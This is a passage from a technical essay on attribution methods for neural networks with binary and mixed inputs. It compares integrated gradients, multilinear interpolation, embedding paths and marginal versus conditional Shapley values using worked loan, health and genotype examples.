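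The motif experiments of Majdandzic and colleagues mainly test whether an attribution map matches the ground truth about the data. Their correction may improve that match by removing information from the map about how the network actually behaves off the simplex.

One reply to the non-identifiability argument is that a gradient has to be faithful only to the network. With $M = 1000$ and $r = 0.5$, lowering $b$ from 1 to 0.9999 lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.4. With $M = 1$, the output would barely change. If someone wants to know how the network behaves on real-valued inputs, for example because a fault or an attacker could feed it a fraction, then 1000 is the right answer, and the flip effect would hide this sensitivity.

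In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) call an attribution locally faithful in the quantitative sense if its scores predict the effect of a small change in the inputs, with an error that shrinks faster than the change itself. They prove that the gradient is the only attribution with this property for a differentiable classifier with continuous inputs. They blame the poor reputation of gradients on applications with discrete inputs, such as words.

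Their proof doesn't extend to binary inputs because their definition covers only changes that lead to another input in the domain. A continuous input can change by arbitrarily small amounts, and only the gradient satisfies the definition for those changes. A binary input can change only by 1. If all the inputs are binary, there are no small changes to test the scores against, so any list of scores satisfies the definition.

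## Integrating gradients from a baseline to the input

The gradient at a binary input is a single slope, which the data don't determine because they contain nothing between the input's two values. Integrated gradients add up the slopes along the line from the baseline to the input. The data can determine this total because it equals the difference between the outputs at two valid inputs.

### When one binary input changes

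Suppose the input and the baseline differ only in one binary coordinate $b$, which is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Every other coordinate travels no distance, so its score is 0. By completeness, $b$ receives the whole difference:

$$\mathrm{IG}_b = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial b}(t, r)\, dt = f(1, r) - f(0, r)$$

This is the flip effect, regardless of what the network does between the corners. In the gated example with $r = 0.5$, the slope for $b$ is 0 until the last $0.5/M$ of the path, where it is $M$. The integral is therefore $M \times 0.5/M = 0.5$ for every $M$.

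The method also works when the slope at the input is too small, the problem Sundararajan and colleagues developed it to solve. The function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2b)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $b$ goes from 0 to 0.5 and is flat after that. Its gradient at $b = 1$ is 0, but its integrated gradient is 1, the same as its flip effect.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points, and a steep, narrow rise can make that sum inaccurate. With $M = 1000$ and $r = 0.5$, the slope is 1000 over the last 0.0005 of the path. A sum over 100 evenly spaced points that includes the end of the path counts this slope once and gives 10 instead of 0.5. A sum over the midpoints of 100 equal intervals misses the rise and gives 0. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) recommends comparing the sum of the scores with the difference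 in output and adding points if the two disagree. This check would catch both errors. For a single flip, two evaluations of the network give the answer without an integral.

### When a real input changes too

Now take the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), so that the gate opens while $r$ rises. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, both coordinates equal $\alpha$, and the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}((M+1)\alpha - M)$. The unit switches on at $\alpha = M/(M+1)$ and stays on for the remaining $1/(M+1)$ of the path. Over that last part the slope is $M$ for $b$ and 1 for $r$, so the scores are

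$$\mathrm{IG}_b = \frac{M}{M+1}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_r = \frac{1}{M+1}$$

| $M$ | Score for $b$ | Score for $r$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 1 |
| 1000 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1 |

The two networks' outputs match on every valid loan form, yet verification and income get equal credit in the first network, while verification gets three times as much as income in the second. Completeness fixes the sum of the scores, but the split depends on where between the corners the ReLU becomes active.

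Other networks with the same outputs on valid inputs can produce any split. The term $c\,b(1-b)\,r$ is 0 at $b = 0$ and $b = 1$, but adding it to the output moves $c/6$ of the credit from $b$ to $r$. If the network computes exactly $br$ and $c$ is 6, the scores change from (1/2, 1/2) to (−1/2, 3/2). Adding the earlier term, $c\,b(1-b)$, doesn't change the scores because its slopes cancel over the path.

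In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan and colleagues apply integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. The network reads one-hot atom types and similar features, and the path scales all of them down to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the scaled inputs don't encode any valid molecule, but argue that the network can still process them because all its operations work on real numbers and the scaled values stay between 0 and 1. They also speculate that the scaling gives meaningful results because it activates the ReLUs along the way and so explores most of what contributes to the prediction.

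All of this is true of the gated example, where the path activates the only ReLU. The scores still depend on where along the path it activates, which the data don't determine.

The molecule scores were still useful. Several carbon atoms with different neighbours received exactly the same score, 0.0043, which led Sundararajan and colleagues to discover that a network with only one convolution layer could not tell those atoms apart. This conclusion doesn't depend on the network's outputs between the corners, because the network treats the atoms identically for any input, valid or not.

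### Interpolating the output instead of the input

The arbitrary split arises because the path feeds the network values such as $b = 0.3$. One can instead evaluate the network at $b = 0$ and $b = 1$ and interpolate between the two outputs:

$$\tilde F(t, r) = (1-t)\,F(0, r) + t\,F(1, r)$$

Every evaluation of $F$ now uses a valid value of $b$. In the gated example, $F(0, r) = 0$ and $F(1, r) = r$, so $\tilde F(t, r) = tr$. At the point $(\alpha, \alpha)$ on the straight path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the partial derivatives with respect to $t$ and $r$ both equal $\alpha$. Integrating them over $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives scores of $(1/2, 1/2)$ for every $M$.

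We can also picture this calculation as an average over paths. On each path, $r$ rises steadily while $b$ jumps from 0 to 1 at a fraction $s$ of the way. The jump raises the output by $s$, which is credited to $b$, and the rest of the path raises it by $1 - s$, which is credited to $r$. Averaging over all possible jump points with equal weight gives 1/2 each. The equal weighting is a convention that the data don't settle, but it is the same for every network, so networks with equal outputs on valid inputs get equal scores.

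For several binary inputs, the formula becomes the multilinear extension, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced for cooperative games. If $B$ is the set of binary inputs that change from 0 to 1, then

$$\tilde F(t, r) = \sum_{S \subseteq B} \Bigl[\prod_{j \in S} t_j \prod_{j \in B \setminus S} (1 - t_j)\Bigr] F(1_S, r)$$

where $1_S$ has a 1 for each input in $S$ and a 0 for the others in $B$. The bracket is the probability that exactly the inputs in $S$ have switched, if each input $j$ switches independently with probability $t_j$.

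When all the inputs that change are binary, the integrated gradients of $\tilde F$ are the Shapley values. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the slope for an input on the diagonal, where all the $t_j$ equal $t$, as the expected effect of switching that input when each of the others has already switched with probability $t$. With $n$ inputs, the probability that only a particular set of $s$ others has switched is $t^s(1-t)^{n-1-s}$. Integrating this probability from $t=0$ to $t=1$ gives $s!\,(n-s-1)!/n!$, the weight in the Shapley formula.

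If real inputs change too, the two methods can differ. Suppose a network computes $br^2$ on valid inputs. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), the interpolated function is $tr^2$, and its integrated gradients are 1/3 for $b$ and 2/3 for $r$. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, because they use only the values at $r = 0$ and $r = 1$. Data with varying incomes can determine the curve $r^2$, so this disagreement is not arbitrary in the way that $M$ is. The two methods divide the joint effect by different rules. Sarpong and Commey identify the rule behind integrated gradients as the Aumann–Shapley value, which economists use to divide a cost among continuous demands.

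*Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) extends the known cases in which the two methods agree. When each input is rescaled to run from 0 at the baseline to 1, the methods agree for any sum of smooth functions of single inputs, for products that apply the same smooth function to each input, and for sums of such products. The product $br$ qualifies, but $br^2$ does not, because it applies a different function to each input.

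#### What the interpolation costs

Multilinear interpolation requires $2^k$ network outputs at each point on the path, where $k$ is the number of binary inputs that differ from the baseline. Ten such inputs require 1,024 outputs per point, and the 36 in the Bangalore house-price model would require too many to compute. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama and colleagues consider three options: multilinear interpolation, a path on which each binary input jumps from one value to the other, and feeding fractions to the network. They prefer the last because it is fast. In their test on the Bangalore model, where all but two inputs are binary, integrated gradients with fractions ranked the features nearly as well as the best method, which is based on Shapley values and much slower. This is some evidence that fractions do little harm in a trained network, but the test measures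 only the order of the features, so it doesn't show whether a score should be 1/2 or 3/4.

Sampling can keep the binary values valid with less computation. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) estimates a feature's Shapley value by adding that feature to random sets of the others and recording how much the output changes. Each set includes every other feature with probability $q$. The average change over these random sets and over all $q$ from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value.

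The same idea works for mixed inputs. For each draw, one moves the real inputs a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path and switches each binary input with probability $\alpha$, then computes the flip effect of each binary input and the gradient for each real one. Averaging these over many draws estimates the multilinear scores. Each draw needs about $k + 1$ outputs and one backward pass instead of $2^k$ outputs, but halving the random error takes four times as many draws.

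A one-hot group has to change in a single step, for example from "employed" to "retired", to keep every sampled input valid. The group then gets one attribution score.

### Choosing a baseline for mixed inputs

The choice of baseline remains open. Zero for every coordinate is common, and Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue that it is right for images because people describing a picture implicitly compare it with a black one. They also argue that one should choose the baseline input and accept whatever output it produces, because it is nearly impossible to work backwards from a desired output to an input. This means accepting that a black image still produces class scores and object boxes.

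In a mixed input, a binary 0 can mean that something is absent, such as a pawn on e4 in a chess network's input, while a 0 in a real-valued coordinate is usually just another measurement. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of blood sugar, where a level of 0 would be fatal and so is a poor way to represent missing information. If a patient did have a level of 0, a zero baseline would give that level a score of 0, because it doesn't differ from the baseline.

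A binary input also gets a score of 0 whenever it equals its baseline, so one of its two possible values always scores 0. In the gated example, an unverified applicant with the highest income is (0, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), the output doesn't change and both scores are 0, even though verification would raise the output to 1. With the baseline (1, 1), which represents a verified applicant with the same income, the score for $b$ is −1. The second baseline is the useful one for an applicant who wants to know why the output is so low.

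Choosing the baseline separately for each coordinate therefore makes sense. A bit can start at 0 if 0 means absence, a measurement can start at a typical value such as the median, and a one-hot group has to start at one of its options. But a combination of individually reasonable values may not match anyone in the data.

Using a real record as the baseline solves that problem, and averaging over many records removes the need to pick one. Sturmfels and colleagues describe a version of this called expected gradients, which draws baselines at random from the training data. Take the input (1, 1) in the gated example and suppose that the data contain four kinds of applicant in equal numbers. With the interpolated output, the scores are as follows:

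| Baseline | Score for $b$ | Score for $r$ | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/4 |

The averaged scores explain how far the output is above its mean over the data. Averaging also means that a bit that is 0 can get a nonzero score, because some baseline records have a 1 there. But averaging doesn't make the path valid. Without the interpolated output, the line from (0, 0) still passes through fractional bits, and $M = 3$ gives averages of 7/16 and 5/16. The scores still depend on $M$, though less than with the single baseline (0, 0).

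Hama and colleagues' model-free method avoids fractional inputs by integrating over the weights of observed records instead of over inputs. At the start of the path, all records have equal weight. Along the path, records that differ from the applicant lose weight until only similar records remain. "Similar" can mean equal for a binary input and within some distance, such as 10% of the range, for a real-valued one. The method tracks how the weighted average of the outputs changes and credits each feature with its part of the change.

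For the four kinds of applicant above, the weighted average is $1/((2-z_b)(2-z_r))$, where $z_b$ and $z_r$ run from 0 to 1. The scores are again 3/8 each, for every $M$. In a particle-physics data set with 16 features, including charges of −1 or +1, the method performed almost as well as the exact Shapley version, which requires computation that grows exponentially with the number of features. Because the method uses only observed outputs, it can give a nonzero score to a feature that the network ignores if that feature is correlated with one the network uses.

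### Paths through embeddings

Some networks cannot take fractional inputs. A language model, for example, looks up each word in a table of learned vectors, known as embeddings. The table has no entry halfway between "good" and "bad", so the path has to run through the embedding space, where the positions of the two words depend on training.

Integrating along a straight line can still give sensible scores. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan and colleagues scaled a language model's word vectors down to zero. When the model predicted "than" as the next word with probability 0.53, integrated gradients gave the preceding word, "more", a score of 0.66, while the plain gradient for "more" was −0.0009.

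Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, objected that points on a straight line can lie far from any real word, in regions where the model had no training. Their method builds a bent path from the word to the baseline, which is the vector of a padding token:

1. Among the nearest neighbours of the current word, pick another word as an anchor.
2. Keep each coordinate of the anchor that lies between the original word and the baseline. Replace the others with values a small step from the current word towards the baseline.
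3. Use the result as the next point on the path, and repeat from the anchor.

The second step makes every coordinate move steadily from one end of the path to the other. It also places the points on the path near real words, though they are usually not words themselves. The score is the sum along the path of each gradient times the change in its coordinate.

Sanyal and Ren tested the method on three language models and three sets of reviews. They removed the 20% of words with the highest scores and measured how much the prediction worsened. In eight of the nine combinations, at least one version of their method did better than straight-line integrated gradients and the other gradient methods they tried. The exception was RoBERTa on IMDB film reviews, where the straight-line method did better on all three measures. For DistilBERT on the SST2 reviews, the average distance from the path to the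 nearest word fell from 0.34 to 0.23.

The method chooses a path for each word separately. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) points out that the resulting sentences can differ in meaning from the original. With other discrete inputs, the method can similarly combine values that are each valid but never occur together in the data. The scores also depend on the embedding. Two networks can give the same output for every sentence but embed the words differently, which leads to different paths and possibly different scores.

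### Mixed models and mixed inputs

Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) developed *Generalized Integrated Gradients* for mixed models, which combine parts that change continuously with parts that jump, rather than for mixed inputs. They had in mind lenders who combine neural networks with ensembles of decision trees. A tree compares inputs with thresholds, so its output is flat except where it jumps. Integrated gradients therefore don't apply to a model that includes trees, even if all its inputs are real-valued. The gated example, by contrast, is a continuous model with a mixed input. For a continuous model, the generalized method is the same as the ordinary one, so it still gives $b$ a score of $M/(M+1)$.

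The method follows the straight line from the baseline to the input and integrates the gradient between jumps in the model's output. When the path crosses a threshold for only one input variable, the method attributes the whole jump to that variable. When the path crosses thresholds for several variables at the same point, the method evaluates the model in all the regions that meet there and uses the Shapley formula to divide the jump among those variables. Further terms handle thresholds at either end of the path.

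A gate made from a tree outputs $r$ if the binary input $b$ is above a threshold $s$ and 0 otherwise, where $s$ can be anywhere between 0 and 1. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output jumps from 0 to $s$ when $b$ crosses the threshold, then rises with $r$ to 1. The scores are therefore $s$ for $b$ and $1 - s$ for $r$. Every $s$ gives the same outputs on valid inputs, so the threshold is as arbitrary as $M$. Software that puts thresholds halfway between neighbouring data values would choose $s = 0.5$, which splits the scores equally.

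That choice would require a lot of computation with many binary inputs. If every threshold is at 0.5, all the binary inputs that change cross their thresholds at the midpoint of the path, and the Shapley formula at that point needs up to $2^k$ outputs. Merrill and colleagues argue that their method is practical because such simultaneous crossings are rare, at no more than a few in a thousand in their studies, but they would be common for binary inputs with thresholds at 0.5.

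Merrill and colleagues describe their method as the only correct one under a small set of reasonable axioms. Four of the axioms are standard: completeness, linearity, a score of zero for inputs the model ignores, and equal scores for inputs that play interchangeable roles. They add four more:

- *Strong symmetry*: if swapping two inputs turns one model into another, it also swaps their scores, as long as the model is continuous between the two endpoints.
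- *Insensitivity to remote change*: the scores depend only on the model's outputs close to the path.
- *Insensitivity to constant variables*: an input with the same value at both ends of the path gets a score of zero.
- *Reflexivity*: exchanging the baseline and the input reverses the sign of every score.

The formal theorem is narrower than the claim. It takes the integral over the continuous stretches as given and proves that only one set of jump terms can complete it. The argument for that integral relies on an older result that integrated gradients are the only path-integration method to satisfy the standard axioms for smooth functions.

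The second added axiom is questionable for mixed inputs. In the gated example, only the two ends of the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) are valid inputs, because $b$ is a fraction everywhere else. The axiom therefore makes the split depend on outputs that no data constrain, and it rules out using the valid inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which the Shapley value uses. Requiring equal scores for networks that agree on valid inputs means giving up this axiom and the uniqueness result that depends on it.

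### A path through observed genotypes

*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse, 2026) still integrates gradients, but along a path through the genotypes of real people. The network predicts Parkinson's disease from a brain scan and 1,654 genetic variants, each coded 0, 1 or 2. The data are 403 samples collected over time from 217 subjects, 157 with the disease and 60 without. The network looks up an embedding for each variant, so the path has to run through embedding space.

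They first checked whether the network uses interactions between variants, since a special path would be of little use otherwise. The full network reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.732, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A version that could only add up the effects of the variants reached 0.681, and a version given only the scan reached 0.664. The gap between the first two was statistically significant ($p = 0.014$), but it doesn't show which interactions matter.

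#### How the path is built

The method links each person in the training data to the five others whose genotypes differ from theirs at the fewest variants. It takes a healthy person as the baseline and finds the shortest route through these links to the subject. The path follows straight lines in embedding space from one person to the next. Each segment's scores sum to the change in output along it, so the scores for the whole path satisfy completeness. The final scores are averages over paths from several healthy people.

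A variant that is the same in the baseline and the subject could receive an attribution score if it changed along the path and then changed back. To prevent this, the method uses only intermediate people who match the baseline and the subject wherever those two agree. If no such path exists, it uses the straight line between them.

This rule looks too strict for such a small sample. A subject and the baseline differ at 612 variants on average and agree at about 1,042, and an intermediate person would have to match them at all 1,042. Even a subject's nearest neighbour differs from the subject at 198 variants on average. If those 198 differences fell at random, the chance that all of them would be among the 612 permitted variants would be below 1 in $10^{80}$. Real genotypes are not random, but the differences would have to line up extraordinarily well with the permitted variants to satisfy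 the rule often. Niwarthana and colleagues report an average path of 4.1 steps but not how often the method used the direct line instead, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit below comes from the observed genotypes.

#### Gradients on and off the observed support

The study compares the new cohort path with a straight line. Genotypes along the cohort path were less improbable given the data, scoring 12.3 on a measure of improbability, compared with 41.7 for the straight line. The gradient's average size was 1.12 on the cohort path and 2.81 on the straight line, and its variance from step to step was 0.09 compared with 0.87. The two paths' rankings of variants had a correlation of only 0.41 and shared 38 of their top 100.

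This fits the idea that gradients are less reliable where the network had no training data. But the cohort path also includes points outside the data. Its segments pass between different people's genotypes, and even the observed genotypes are paired with the subject's own scan, a combination that usually belongs to nobody.

#### Deletion and insertion

To test the rankings, Niwarthana and colleagues removed the highest-ranked variants first and tracked the prediction. A good ranking makes the prediction fall quickly, which gives a small area under the deletion curve. They also restored variants in the same order, and in this test a good ranking gives a large area under the insertion curve.

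The outcome depends on what replaces a removed variant, so Niwarthana and colleagues used two protocols with opposite biases. The per-variant protocol sets each removed variant to its reference value and leaves the others alone, which favours methods that score variants independently. The support-preserving protocol then replaces the altered genotype with the most similar one in the data, which favours the cohort path. They treat the per-variant protocol as the more important test because it is biased against their method.

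| Method | Per-variant: deletion (lower is better) | Per-variant: insertion (higher is better) | Support-preserving: deletion | Support-preserving: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Expected gradients | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Discretized integrated gradients | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
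| Finite differences | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Shapley values, observed backgrounds | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Cohort path | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The cohort path clearly beats ordinary integrated gradients under both protocols, but its lead over the simpler alternatives is small. Finite differences, which change one variant at a time and record the effect, come within 0.01 of it under the per-variant protocol. Approximate Shapley values, which fill in missing variants from observed genotypes, match it on deletion and do slightly better on insertion. The reported significance tests compare each method with integrated gradients, so they don't show whether the cohort path is better than either alternative. The test set is also only about 22 people, a tenth of the subjects.

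#### Recovering planted variants

Deletion and insertion measure agreement with the network. To test whether the methods find the variants that cause a disease, Niwarthana and colleagues simulated people from real human DNA sequences, which preserves the natural correlations between variants, and chose 30 variants as the causes. In one version of the simulation, the variants' effects add up. The other includes interactions between pairs of variants and effects that are not proportional to the number of copies. Each method is scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 0.018 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

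| Method | Interactions, 200 people | Interactions, 500 | Interactions, 2,000 | Additive, 500 | Additive, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Discretized integrated gradients | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Finite differences | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Shapley values, observed backgrounds | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
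| Cohort path | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

With additive effects, the choice of method makes almost no difference. With interactions and 2,000 people, the cohort path scores 0.57 and ordinary integrated gradients 0.31. Shapley values and finite differences are again much closer to the cohort path, at 0.52 and 0.48. This is the study's best evidence for the cohort path, because the right answer doesn't depend on the network or on how variants are removed.

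With 200 people, roughly the size of the real data set, every method does poorly. The cohort path scores 0.19, or 0.31 if variants almost perfectly correlated with a planted one also count as correct. Niwarthana and colleagues conclude that their rankings for the real subjects are weak evidence about individual variants. Six of the cohort path's top 100 variants were at known Parkinson's locations, compared with 1.7 expected by chance. Finite differences and the Shapley method each found five, and integrated gradients found three.

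The cohort path was more consistent than the other methods. Across networks trained from five random seeds, its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for finite differences, 0.74 for the Shapley method and 0.52 for integrated gradients. Finite differences failed completeness, with a normalised gap of 0.29, compared with 0.008 for the cohort path.

None of these results ranks the genetic variants against the brain scan. The scan stays fixed along the path, so it has no score. The variant scores account only for how the output would differ if the same scan came with a healthy person's genotype. Scoring both would require a baseline scan and a path that changes the scan along with the genotype.

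## Scores from removing or replacing features

Other methods score a feature by removing it, running the network again and recording how much the output changes. They need only the network's outputs, so they can keep every binary input at exactly 0 or 1. In the gated example, they never feed the network a value such as $b = 0.3$, and their scores don't depend on $M$.

A network has a fixed number of inputs and can't run with one missing, so removing a feature means replacing its value with another. The scores depend on the replacement.

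### Three ways to fill in a removed feature

In the Shapley formula, $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ keep their actual values. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways to fill in the other features' values. In the table, $\bar S$ stands for the removed features and $X$ for a random record from the data.

| Version | $v(S)$ | Source of the replacement values |
|---|---|---|
| Single-baseline | $f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$ | one fixed baseline $x'$ |
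| Marginal | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$ | all records |
| Conditional | $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | records that match the input on the kept features |

Suppose a method keeps a loan applicant's income and removes the field that records whether the bank has verified it. With a baseline of 0, the single-baseline version fills in "no". The marginal version fills in "yes" as often as "yes" occurs among all applicants. The conditional version fills in "yes" as often as it occurs among applicants with the same income.

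The marginal and conditional versions agree if the features are independent. With every feature removed, both give the average output over the data, so each version's scores add up to the applicant's output minus that average.

### The gated example with replacements from the data

Take the input (1, 1), a verified applicant with the highest income. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of all applicants are verified, and that income is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and independent of verification. The marginal version then needs four averages:

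| Kept features | Reason | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| None | the gate is open with probability $p$, and $r$ averages 1/2 | $p/2$ |
| $b = 1$ | the gate is open, and $r$ averages 1/2 | $1/2$ |
| $r = 1$ | the gate is open with probability $p$ | $p$ |
| Both | the actual input | $1$ |

If $b$ comes first, it raises the average from $p/2$ to $1/2$. If it comes second, it raises it from $p$ to 1. The same reasoning applies to $r$, and averaging over the two orders gives

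$$\phi_b = \tfrac12\left[\tfrac{1-p}{2} + (1-p)\right] = \tfrac{3(1-p)}{4}, \qquad \phi_r = \tfrac12\left[\tfrac{p}{2} + \tfrac12\right] = \tfrac{1+p}{4}$$

| Share of verified applicants, $p$ | Score for $b$ | Score for $r$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.475 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.675 | 0.275 | 0.95 |

A rarer bit gets a higher score because the method compares each applicant with the average applicant. When only one applicant in ten is verified, the gate is usually closed and the average output is 0.05, so opening the gate accounts for most of the rise to 1. When nine in ten are verified, the gate would probably have been open anyway. If everyone were verified, $b$ would score 0, although the network would depend on it just as much. The single-baseline version with baseline (0, 0) gives each input 1/2 regardless of $p$.

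With the baseline (0, 0), both scores were zero for an unverified applicant with the highest income, (0, 1). The marginal scores are $-3p/4$ for $b$ and $p/4$ for $r$, or −0.375 and 0.125 when half of all applicants are verified. Income gets a positive score even though it cannot change the output for an unverified applicant. This is because when income is added first, the verification field is still missing, so a high income raises the expected output.

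### Combinations that nobody has

The marginal version draws replacements without regard to the features it keeps, so it can combine values that never occur together. For example, a health form might have a yes/no field $s$ for smoking and a real-valued field $k$ for cigarettes per day, scaled so that 1 means twenty. Explaining the output for someone who smokes twenty a day requires keeping $k = 1$ while drawing $s$ from the whole data set. If one person in five smokes, the network evaluates a non-smoker with twenty cigarettes a day in four draws out of five.

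The encoding can produce this input, so it is valid in the sense used so far, but it does not occur in the observed data. Training therefore does not constrain the network's output there. For example, adding $c(1-s)k$ to the network, for any number $c$, changes no real person's output, because $k$ is 0 for non-smokers and $1-s$ is 0 for smokers. But when $k = 1$ and $s$ is missing, the average output rises by $0.8c$, which moves $0.4c$ of credit from $s$ to $k$. Keeping binary inputs at 0 or 1 removes the dependence on $M$, but marginal scores can still depend on quantities that the data do not determine.

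The tampered loan model of Anders and colleagues shows the same weakness. In a linear model, a feature's marginal score is its coefficient times the distance from its mean. The bank's added term, which is 0 for every applicant, therefore makes gender look negligible in the marginal scores, as it did in the gradient. Conditional scores don't change, because they depend only on outputs for combinations of feature values that occur. The bank's other trick, adding a curve that is 0 at both values of gender, changes neither kind of score.

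As before, a one-hot group has to act as a single feature, whichever version one uses.

### True to the model or true to the data

In their paper on the *shapr* software package for conditional Shapley values, Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) object to marginal replacement because it evaluates the model at implausible combinations of feature values, where its output has little practical relevance. Conditional replacement avoids this but can credit features that the network doesn't use.

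Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, used health records of 25,535 people to build a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its marginal score was 0, but its conditional score was nonzero because it is correlated with the features the model uses. Including it in the conditional calculation also lowered the scores of the other features.

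The same thing happens in the gated example if the form has a second box that always matches $b$ but that the network ignores. With $p = 0.5$, adding this box changes the conditional scores at (1, 1) from 3/8 each for $b$ and $r$ to 1/6 for each box and 5/12 for $r$. The score for income therefore changes even though the network is the same.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal version on causal grounds. Entering a different income into a network is an intervention that leaves its other inputs unchanged, whereas conditioning on a different income also changes what one expects those inputs to be. The theoretical justification for the popular software package SHAP uses the conditional version, but the package computes the marginal one as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that this approximation is the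 right quantity and that trying to bring it closer to the conditional version is a mistake.

The marginal version is easiest to justify when a refused loan applicant wants to know what would change the decision. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on LendingClub loans. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal or conditional score, then replaced up to ten features with their means, in order of rank. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than following the conditional one.

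This test favours the marginal version almost by construction. The model is linear in the log odds of default, so a feature's marginal score is exactly the change from setting that feature to its mean. The result still shows that conditional scores can be a poor guide to changing a model's output.

Conditional scores are more useful when the model is only a means of studying the world. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Ranking genes by their conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by their marginal scores. Spreading credit among correlated genes helps here because a gene that the model leaves out may be the real cause. Fitting an elastic net, which spreads its weights over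 correlated features, also made the marginal scores reflect the correlations better, so a researcher can instead address the problem by changing the model.

Conditional scores could also reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature, such as gender, that its developers left out. Chen and colleagues point out that a simple correlation analysis can also do this.

The conditional version also needs many records that match the input. Sundararajan and Najmi found it highly sensitive to sparse data, and a real-valued input makes almost any data set sparse. An exact income may occur only once. Matching on it then leaves only the applicant's own record, so income alone seems to determine the output. A second real-valued field that also identifies the applicant gets the same score as income, even if the network ignores it. Practical methods therefore have to estimate the conditional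 distribution from similar records instead of exact matches.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third way to fill in the removed features, using the values they would be likely to take if someone set the kept features. If two features are correlated only because they share a cause, setting one doesn't affect the other, and the scores equal the marginal ones. If each feature influences the other, the scores equal the conditional ones. The method requires causal knowledge that a table of data does not contain.

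Without that knowledge, it makes sense to distinguish between rules and tendencies. For a rule, such as non-smokers smoking no cigarettes, treating $s$ and $k$ as one feature removes the impossible combinations from the marginal version without crediting fields that the network ignores, although the two fields then share a score. If there is only a tendency, such as richer applicants being verified more often, an applicant who asks about the network's behaviour has good reason to prefer marginal scores, provided that the combinations these scores rely on are common enough in the data for training to have constrained the output.

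### Conditional inference trees

When all features are categorical and have few categories, one can estimate the conditional distribution by counting records. Counting doesn't work with real-valued features. A common alternative assumes that all features jointly follow a Gaussian distribution, but this works poorly for one-hot groups because a sample for "retired" can be 0.37, which again produces fractional inputs. Each option also becomes a separate player in the Shapley calculation. Two categorical features with four options each and two real-valued features become eight players, even if one option in each group is left out as the reference. This raises the number of sets from 16 to 256.

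Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas (2020), in *Explaining predictive models with mixed features using Shapley values*, use decision trees instead. For each set $S$, their method works as follows:

1. Test whether the removed features are statistically independent of each kept feature. If the tests find no dependence, stop.
2. Otherwise, choose the kept feature with the strongest evidence of dependence and split the records into two groups by its value.
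3. Repeat both steps within each group.
4. Find the final group to which the input belongs and draw the removed features from the records in it.

The tree handles categories without one-hot encoding, and every value it draws comes from a real record. If it has split on the smoking field, a non-smoker gets cigarette counts only from other non-smokers. Otherwise, it can still give a non-smoker a smoker's cigarette count.

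Redelmeier and colleagues simulated data from a known distribution so that they could calculate the true conditional Shapley values. They drew correlated Gaussian variables, cut some of them into categories, and trained a linear model on 1,000 records. They measured error as the average absolute difference between the estimated and true values.

With ten categorical features of four options each and a correlation of 0.9, the error was 0.071 for the trees and 0.341 for a method that assumes independence. With uncorrelated features, the errors were 0.017 and 0.015. The mixed experiment had two categorical features with four options each and two real-valued ones:

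| Method | Correlation 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
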